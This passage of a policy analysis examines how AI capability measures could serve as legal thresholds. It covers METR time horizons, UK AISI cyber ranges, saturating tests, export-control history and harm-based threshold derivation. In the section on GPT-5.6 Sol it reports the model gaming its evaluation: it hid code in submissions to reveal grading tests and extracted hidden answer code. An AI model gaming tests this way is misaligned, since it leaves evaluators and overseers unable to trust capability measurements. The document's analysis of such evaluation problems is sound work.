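A careless drafter could easily write the misreading into law. If a statute covered any model "able to work autonomously for eight hours", a developer could truthfully reply that its model took only two hours to finish every task that takes a person eight. Businesses have already read too much into METR's chart of time horizons. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes chief executives radically changing strategy because AI might replace whole departments, although the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can do.

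### How much the number moves

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five lasted 16 hours or more. That May, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, regulators would have had almost no tasks for testing whether a model reached it.

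METR also had to correct its own software, which until 3 March 2026 penalised steep slopes, a common statistical technique called regularisation. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction would take a model reported at 9.5 hours down to 7.6. If the legal threshold had been eight hours, the model's developer might have delayed a release because of a software mistake.

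In a note later that month, a researcher at METR worked out how much other reasonable choices would change the results.

| Choice | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Drawing a different set of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Using another curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 5 to 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
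| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

A developer could lower its model's score by making the model more reliable at trivial tasks, which is a problem for a legal measure. In one check, the researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The original curve had to stay shallow to fit a few odd failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, it could fall more steeply among the long tasks.

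Developers could have trained on the public tasks, which make up about 15 percent of the suite. Excluding them lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine. Either including or excluding the tasks would have been defensible, but an eight-hour threshold would have triggered the duty only if they were included.

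Most of METR's alternatives lower the recent estimates, but at least one plausible correction raises them. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, because people often fail for irrelevant reasons. But if only the fastest of several people finishes, the task looks shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including the failures raised models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent. In a dispute over a model near the threshold, the developer's expert could cite METR's correction for noise, and the regulator's expert could cite the correction for failed attempts.

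Difficulty for AI also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A law that tightened duties at each tenfold increase would tighten them after unequal gains in capability.

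The trend has held up much better than the individual scores. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 percent under every variation. A legislature could use that trend to plan, but a court would need to know about a particular model.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different results from the same runs. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

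| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

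The choice of rule also changed how the model compared with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that under the normal rule the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under either of the other rules, its estimate was far above theirs.

A statute that named the metric would have to say which rule for scoring cheating applies. Under METR's normal rule, a model that cheated on every long task would get a very low score and could escape the duty. Repeating those tasks with the loopholes closed, as suggested earlier, would prevent that.

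METR still reached the overall judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. If a law had required an evaluator's reasoned opinion that June, METR could have given a single answer instead of three different time horizons. But part of the evidence for that opinion came from the company METR was assessing.

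OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. METR could freely publish only the parts based on public information. If a legal duty depended on the score, the evaluator would need a right to publish it, or at least send it to the regulator, without the developer's approval.

### The November 2026 update

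METR replaced much of this evidence on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to the paper's full title, these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on these tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have horizons of about a human working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. The original study found a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, or about three- to fourfold growth a year. If a legislature had based a schedule of rising thresholds on the older trend, the thresholds would already be well behind the models.

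Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. On METR's earlier tasks, about 80 percent of such estimates were within a factor of four of the best available figure for the true length. If the new estimates are no more accurate, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 to 160 hours. Estimating is understandable, because timing an expert on a week-long task takes a week, but a developer with money at stake would challenge the estimates one by one.

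Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it for models a year earlier. There are still too few judgement tasks to measure how fast models are improving at them.

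Some of the gap probably comes from training. Developers can train models on any task that software can grade, so models get a lot of practice at those tasks. This is inconvenient for a law, because automatically graded tasks are also the easiest to defend in court.

Data from inside the companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the chart-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google, so the chart-based estimates would be roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, respectively. However, Naam derived the chart-based estimates from Epoch's index, and METR did not measure them directly.

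The comparison doesn't mean a regulator should discount every time horizon by a factor of 30 or 40. Employees' requests are often vague and depend on knowledge of the company, but much of hacking is closer to METR's original tasks, because an attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works.

The update also introduces a capability index, the MCI, with its own statistical method. METR now publishes more than one measure of general ability and has used several versions of its task suite, so a statute referring to "METR's score" would be ambiguous. The statute would have to name the measure, the version of the suite, the success rate and the treatment of cheating.

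### A threshold of eight hours

Suppose a law imposes stricter duties on models with a 50% time horizon of eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If errors below the estimate follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-six chance that the true figure is under eight hours.

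The statute could apply the duty when the estimate reaches eight hours, when the whole interval is above eight hours, or when any part of it is. The table shows how each rule would apply to METR's published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from the older, smaller suite.

| Model | Estimate and interval, in hours | Estimate at 8 or more | Whole interval above 8 | Any part above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
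| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 (1.8 to 20.4) | No duty | No duty | Duty |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 (5.3 to 66) | Duty | No duty | Duty |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 (5 to 40) | Duty | No duty | Duty |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 (8.5 to 55) | Duty | Duty | Duty |

Under the strictest standard of proof, only Mythos Preview would face the duty, clearing the threshold by half an hour. Under the most cautious rule, the law would also cover a model estimated at less than five hours. As with the safety margins discussed earlier, the cautious rule suits a duty to test further, while an order to stop sales calls for the strict one. Neither rule would have worked well near eight hours on these suites, because the intervals are so wide that developers could not predict which side of the threshold a new model would fall on.

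A regulator would have to pay for more long tasks to narrow the intervals, since repeat runs would barely help. Having three experts complete each of 100 new tasks of about 16 hours would take 4,800 hours. At $100 an hour that is $480,000, plus the cost of writing the tasks and of failed attempts. Even CAISI could afford this, but at the current pace, testing the best models a year later would require tasks ten times as long.

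### The dangers it would miss

Better timing would not help with biological weapons, because METR's established suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. A model's score on these tasks cannot be used to infer its ability in biology, since horizons can differ greatly between fields. METR's follow-up work found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

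OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how far these abilities can diverge. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models, including the small and cheap Luna, as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, but none reached that level in AI self-improvement. A regulator relying on a time horizon for software and research tasks would have had no reason to examine Luna's knowledge of pathogens.

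Expert hours are a poor unit for this danger. A bacterial culture that has to grow overnight takes just as long for a professor as for a beginner, so including one lengthens a task without making it harder. An expert might need only five minutes to spot why a procedure keeps failing, while a novice could be stuck for weeks. A model that gave the same advice would have completed a five-minute task, and the law would class it as weak even though it had removed the novice's main obstacle. For biology, a regulator needs to measure uplift directly.

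UK AISI already calculates separate time horizons for hacking, which would suit a cyber duty better than METR's mixed suite of tasks. METR's own measure is closest to the danger that California's proposed cap on self-improvement addresses. A regulator could use a long horizon on that measure as a reason to examine how a developer uses the model in its research. To decide whether the model could run that research without people, the regulator would also need to know how well it chooses research directions and judges evidence, which METR has only begun to test.

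## What happens to a threshold when models outgrow the test?

A test that has become too easy for the best models can still show that they are above a fixed line. Suppose a law uses 100 hacking tasks to set two tiers of duties. A developer whose model solves at least 50 must protect its weights more strongly, and one whose model solves at least 90 must also pass an outside review before release. This year three developers' models solve 30, 60 and 92 tasks, so the developers have different duties. Two years later their new models solve 97, 98 and 99. The test is saturated, but it still shows that all three models are above both lines, so each developer has both duties, as the legislature intended.

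The legislature can no longer use this test to add a third tier for far more dangerous models, because there is almost no room left above 99. A regulator also can't use it to rank the three leading models, because with 100 independent tasks, chance alone typically moves a score of 98 by about 1.4 points. One of the three might be able to shut down a power grid and still score about the same as the others.

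Developers also lose a way of showing that a model is safe. A low score on a hard test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a near-perfect score cannot show that it falls short of the next level of danger. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the "Critical" level for hacking.

### Two simulated company networks

UK AISI tests models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small and weakly defended company network with a planted route of 32 steps. UK AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

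UK AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. UK AISI did not deliberately add a way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account, and must recover the stored password code of the research section's chief administrator.

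AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The table combines the run counts from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) with the median times and costs.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful completed runs | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
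| Median time | Not applicable | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | Not applicable | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several test conditions that helped the models. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defender responded to the attacks, and the security updates dated from before September 2026. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation. UK AISI had also set up the router wrongly, so a model could make its connections appear to come from inside the network and skip the outer machines. But better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide might have improved the results.

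UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both models. If a statute had used Zero Energy itself as the test, both models would clearly have met the threshold. If the statute had instead described the ability to break into well-defended real networks, OpenAI's lawyers could have cited the router and the lack of defenders to argue that the results didn't show that ability. Fixing those faults would make the test harder, and the old results would not apply to the new version.

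### How long each network would have separated models

Suppose a law had imposed a duty on any model that completed The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts. In April 2026, it would at first have applied only to Mythos Preview. UK AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes that model as the second to complete The Last Ones. The test had therefore set Mythos Preview apart for less than a month.

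A stricter pass mark would have lasted slightly longer. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A law that required success in half the attempts would have covered only the newer Mythos. But with only ten attempts each, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Zero Energy would have perfectly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it would not have separated the two Astra models from each other. Nobody yet knows whether Anthropic's or Google's newest models would fall on the same side as GPT-5.6 Sol or its successors, because UK AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and expects to test other companies' models later.

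Even a perfect record leaves some doubt about whether a model meets a high threshold. A model that succeeds 78 percent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding in 12 runs out of 12. The result for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore strong evidence that its success rate is above 50 percent, but not that it is above 90 percent. Showing that it is above 90 percent with the same confidence would take 29 successes in a row, which would cost about $4,900 at $168 a run.

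Both Astra models reached a 100 percent success rate, but the newer one cost about 39 percent as much. A law could therefore set its upper tier at success within a given budget, such as $200 a run, instead of at a higher success rate. The law would also have to fix the price of computation, because a developer sets its own prices and could raise them to keep its model out of the upper tier.

Scoring the separate steps of an attack would give earlier warning. On the range The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 got halfway but never finished, so officials could see that models were getting close. A range without a planted route is more realistic, but it has no fixed list of steps, so a regulator may see only failures until a model succeeds.

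Harder tests already exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware.

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The threshold could be raised to the Elite level. But both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for these models. A law that imposed heavier duties at each higher level could place a model in the Hard tier before it had qualified for the Medium one.

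New tests also take time to build. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would have slightly more than doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models were ahead of that trend. Test designers therefore have to plan for models much more capable than those they can try their test on. METR has the same trouble with tasks longer than 16 hours.

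### Four ways to keep a threshold working

One option is to link each new test to the old scale, as Epoch AI does statistically for its index. The law then keeps one number, which helps developers plan, but the organisation that chooses the new tests gains a good deal of power. Linking works only if some models get middling scores on the new test. The success rates on Zero Energy are all zero or 100 percent, so they show that its difficulty lies between the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but not where.

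Another option is to define coverage relative to other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier for its membership rules if it outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum's *Our mission* allows the comparison to use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, and explains that the definition is deliberately broad so that more companies can contribute.

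The Forum's comparison would be easier to apply as a legal test than the European comparison with the most advanced models, which can change overnight if a rival releases a better one. The Forum's reference models have been on sale for a year, so a developer can test its own model against them before release. A 12-month window would also cover strong models that trail the leaders, such as GLM 5.3, which is about half a year behind on hacking.

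The number of models the definition covers would depend on the pace of progress. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's general index, so a model within 14 points of the leader would be covered. If progress slowed to 2 points a year, only models within 2 points of the leader would be covered. Brundage and colleagues, who use a similar one-year definition, acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. To cover specialised models, they suggest a separate threshold for each danger, which is the same remedy as for an index.

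A relative threshold, such as the European definition, most benefits companies behind the frontier, because the law stops covering their models as the leaders advance. The public then loses protection from those models, which remain as dangerous as before and probably get cheaper to run.

A fixed line avoids this, because a developer has the duty once its model can do a described dangerous thing, however many other models can do the same. This benefits people exposed to the danger but burdens small firms and open-weight developers, who might not have long to prepare. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in UK AISI's internal hacking evaluations. The gap has since narrowed, although AISI cautions that this may not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

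The regulator would also have more models to supervise each year. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions. That would help with models that cross the threshold but pose little danger, such as one that runs only inside a hospital.

The last option is for an agency to reset the test or the figure on a schedule. Who gains depends on whose evidence the agency uses. For a duty based on a specific danger, a fixed threshold with new tiers above it seems better than repeated resets, because the old test remains good evidence for the lower tier. A relative definition suits lighter duties, such as reporting on new models. American export controls on supercomputers show how resets can go wrong.

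### The supercomputer limit

These controls set a speed threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed government approval to sell computers above the threshold to certain countries, which might use them to design weapons. In November 1997 Congress wrote a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS into a statute. The President could change the threshold but first had to send Congress a report and wait 60 days.

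By August 2000 the limit for countries such as Russia and China was 28,000 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The limit had reached 85,000 by January 2002, when the President announced a rise to 190,000, 95 times the figure set in the statute little more than four years earlier. Without the increases, the law would have covered ordinary office computers. New desktops in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006).

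Resetting a threshold can change how a law works as well as how much it covers. After an earlier threshold increase in 1996, computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters took over screening buyers and keeping records of them. Another GAO report titled *Export Controls* found that the information exporters had sent to the government was incomplete.

The government increasingly justified new limits by what buyers could already get. Before the 2002 increase, it predicted that machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available within months. GAO found that the increases "were not adequately justified" and relied too heavily on evidence from computer industry associations, IT World Canada reported. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the government's report to Congress had focused on availability. McLoughlin and Fergusson write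 that many members of Congress also worried that such reports did not clearly assess the effect on national security.

The government had a point, since refusing to sell a computer achieves little if the buyer can get the same one elsewhere. An AI regulator will hear this argument as soon as open-weight models cross its threshold, and the argument will sometimes be right, because guarding a model's weights protects nobody if a free model is at least as good. But a widely available capability can still be dangerous, so an agency that raises a threshold should have to say whether it is doing so because the capability is widely available or because it is harmless.

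Raising the threshold could not fix the flaw in its unit, MTOPS, which gave credit for short calculations. Cheap processors had become very fast at these in order to handle sound and video. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), MTOPS overstated these processors' usefulness for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The formula therefore treated collections of ordinary processors much like the specialised supercomputers that mattered most for security.

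People had been proposing replacements since 1999, including counting processors. Each raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The 2006 rule finally switched to a measure of high-precision arithmetic and gave specialised vector processors three times the weight of others. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report on the new limit did not fully meet the statute's requirements.

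Officials also lost track of old figures elsewhere in the rules. One provision exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from an extra procedure. After the main limit rose from 260 to 2,000 in 1998, no controlled computer was slow enough to qualify, but the exemption stayed until 2006. Another control began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1985 Intel 386 processor. The Bureau converted that limit into the new unit and kept it. A drafter can avoid such leftovers by defining the threshold once and having every other provision refer to that definition.

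### Who can change the number now

The European Commission has the broadest power of this kind. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it can change the 10²⁵ compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend this period by another three.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still in force in December. Raising it would help developers whose models are just above it, but everyone already knows the current number.

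The delay also creates a growing mismatch within the Act, because the compute figure stays fixed while the capability definition rises with the best models. Each year, more models will be trained with over 10²⁵ operations yet fall well short of the most advanced ones, so more developers will have good grounds to contest their classification. A delegated act naming a current capability test could give the Commission a consistent way to decide those cases.

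California's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the State of California, these definitions should reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The legislature would have to pass any change, and an ordinary California bill passed in the autumn takes effect the following January, so a change recommended on the first deadline, 1 January 2027, would probably not apply until 2028.

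A US federal agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final version. It must then wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. A White House review typically adds several months for economically important rules. The reporting rule under Executive Order 14110 was still unfinished when the order ended, almost 15 months after President Biden signed it. At UK AISI's estimated pace, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about sixfold in one year of rulemaking.

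An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in October 2023, when it waived the 30-day wait for new limits on selling AI chips to China. Congress could also shorten the comment period, exempt updates from White House review or set a deadline for the final rule. Faster updates would give developers and outside experts less time to find mistakes, and the agency would still have to defend the result in court.

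Agencies often miss deadlines, so a deadline needs a consequence. A statute could keep the old test in force until the agency adopts a harder one, and in the meantime impose the strictest duties on the developer of any model that scores above the old test's highest threshold. Developers who thought their models belonged in a lower tier would then have a reason to help build the new test quickly.

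## How can a test score be tied to real-world harm?

Suppose a statute imposes stricter duties on the developer of any model that solves at least 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks. A developer whose model solves 42 percent will ask why the threshold isn't 45, and the legislature will need an answer based on harm. AI companies have mostly avoided this question in their own frameworks by defining thresholds in words instead of numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for setting thresholds at "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same criticism of "meaningful uplift" in biology.

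### Working backwards from harm

A higher score matters to the public if it means more uplift, if the uplift leads to more successful attacks, and if those attacks cause more damage. Risk analysts write the end of this chain as a product:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The harm a model adds is the total harm with the model minus the total harm without it. A legislature can start with the added harm it would tolerate and work back to a test score. The numbers in the example below are invented.

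Suppose criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year, in which they lock a company's files and demand payment. If 5 percent succeed and each success costs $2 million, the yearly harm is 10,000 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $1 billion. The legislature decides that a new model may add at most $200 million a year. That equals the cost of 100 more successful attacks, so the success rate may rise from 5 to 6 percent. If trials show that every 10 points on the hacking test add a quarter of a percentage point to attackers' success rate, a model reaches that limit at a score of 40 percent, which becomes the threshold.

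The table shows what happens when one assumption changes tenfold.

| Changed assumption | Tolerable rise in success rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 point | 40% |
| Each success costs $20 million | 0.1 points | 4% |
| Each success costs $200,000 | 10 points | None, since even a perfect score adds too little harm |
| Every 10 points on the test add 2.5 points of success | 1 point | 4% |
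| The legislature tolerates $2 billion | 10 points | None, for the same reason |

A model could also add harm by enabling more attacks, even if each attack was no more likely to work. If it let criminals make 12,000 attempts instead of 10,000, with the success rate still at 5 percent, the extra 100 successes would use up the allowance by themselves. A test of the model's hacking skill would not measure this effect, which depends on price, speed and how many criminals get access.

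### Biology: trials with novices

The strongest evidence on uplift in biology comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants had to teach themselves how to do five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

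Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Models seemed to help with parts of the work. 69 percent of the model group succeeded at growing cells, against 55 percent of the internet group, though that gap could be due to chance. The model group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies a novice's success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

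If a law allowed up to a 1.5-fold increase, this trial could not have determined whether the models exceeded that limit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but novices succeeded far less often. By the standard formula, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

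The result may also be out of date, since the models are now well over a year old. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, so more experienced users might have got more help. But the researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, which a real attacker could not count on. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

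Models appear to help novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on the computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5 to 28 percent. Both this study and the laboratory trial are controlled experiments, but a regulator who measured uplift by this study's results would set a much stricter threshold than one who used the trial's.

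Companies' own trials have mostly tested only written plans. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tested Llama 3 before release. Teams wrote fictitious plans for a biological or chemical attack, some with the internet alone and some with the model as well, and specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and probability of success. OpenAI has run a similar study. *Dark Speculation* (2025) reports that access to a model made little difference to the plans in an exercise by the research organisation RAND. The few public trials of hands-on work before 2026 were very short or had ten participants or fewer.

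With so little evidence, companies have acted on suspicion. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" risk in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic has written that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), who report both cases in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a common threshold for biology from expected harm. They concluded that nobody yet has the necessary data, above all estimates of how much models help at each stage of an attack.

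The stages matter because an attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has one stage that depends on information and three that depend on materials and manual skill. Without a model, the chance of success is 20 percent at the first stage and 10 percent at each of the others, or 0.02 percent overall. A model that raises the chance at the first stage to 80 percent raises the overall chance to 0.08 percent. The attacker is four times as likely to succeed but still fails more than 999 times in 1,000. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, the model would add 6,000 expected deaths a year.

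### Hacking: from benchmarks to losses

Hacking is easier to study because attacks are common and testers can safely repeat them on simulated networks. But no data directly link a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the link.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they first estimated four figures for attacks without AI: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They asked how each figure would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task, then repeated this for harder tasks. They used a computer to draw thousands of combinations from the answers, which produced a range of yearly losses.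 A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses. No single factor explained the increase across all nine, which is a reason not to base a law on the chance of success alone. But the estimates are weak. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the estimate without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five experts. Where they could compare the two methods, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their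 exact numbers for decisions.

Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm from a single model in dollars. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and divided it among ten kinds of attack. They attributed $80 billion to phishing, for example, based on 80 million attempts, a 10 percent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success. They then estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could buy access to it. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer's safeguards would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if anyone could buy it.

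Nearly every input is the researchers' own assumption, and they describe the result as an illustration. The developer would have to cut access to 7.4 percent if the baseline were $100 billion, and to 0.74 percent if it were $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, so a developer's lawyer could cite an official and much smaller number. The calculation also leaves out what defenders gain from AI. Still, open public access would add more than $1 billion a year in estimated harm at every baseline in the range.

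These researchers propose that stricter safeguards begin once a model's success rate on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated network, is distinguishable from zero at a budget of 100 million tokens. They justify this threshold by the change from no successes to some, not by their harm calculation, and say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. Under their statistical rule, a single success is always enough to cross the threshold, so whoever sets the number of attempts would partly decide whether a model crosses it.

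A regulator who knows only that a model is good at finding software flaws cannot work out how many of those flaws attackers will exploit or how much harm will follow. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November, the number of flaws recorded in 2026 was more than double the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled too. These figures do not show how much damage each exploited flaw caused, or how many of the others defenders fixed in time.

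### Who decides what is tolerable

The idea of deriving a capability threshold from a tolerable level of harm comes largely from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). The paper defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum rise in the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. A regulator or company would first set that limit, then map the ways a model could lead to the harm, and finally find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would depend on the capability threshold, because testers can measure capability more reliably than risk. The paper recommends that risk estimates inform the capability threshold but not determine it, at least until the estimates improve.

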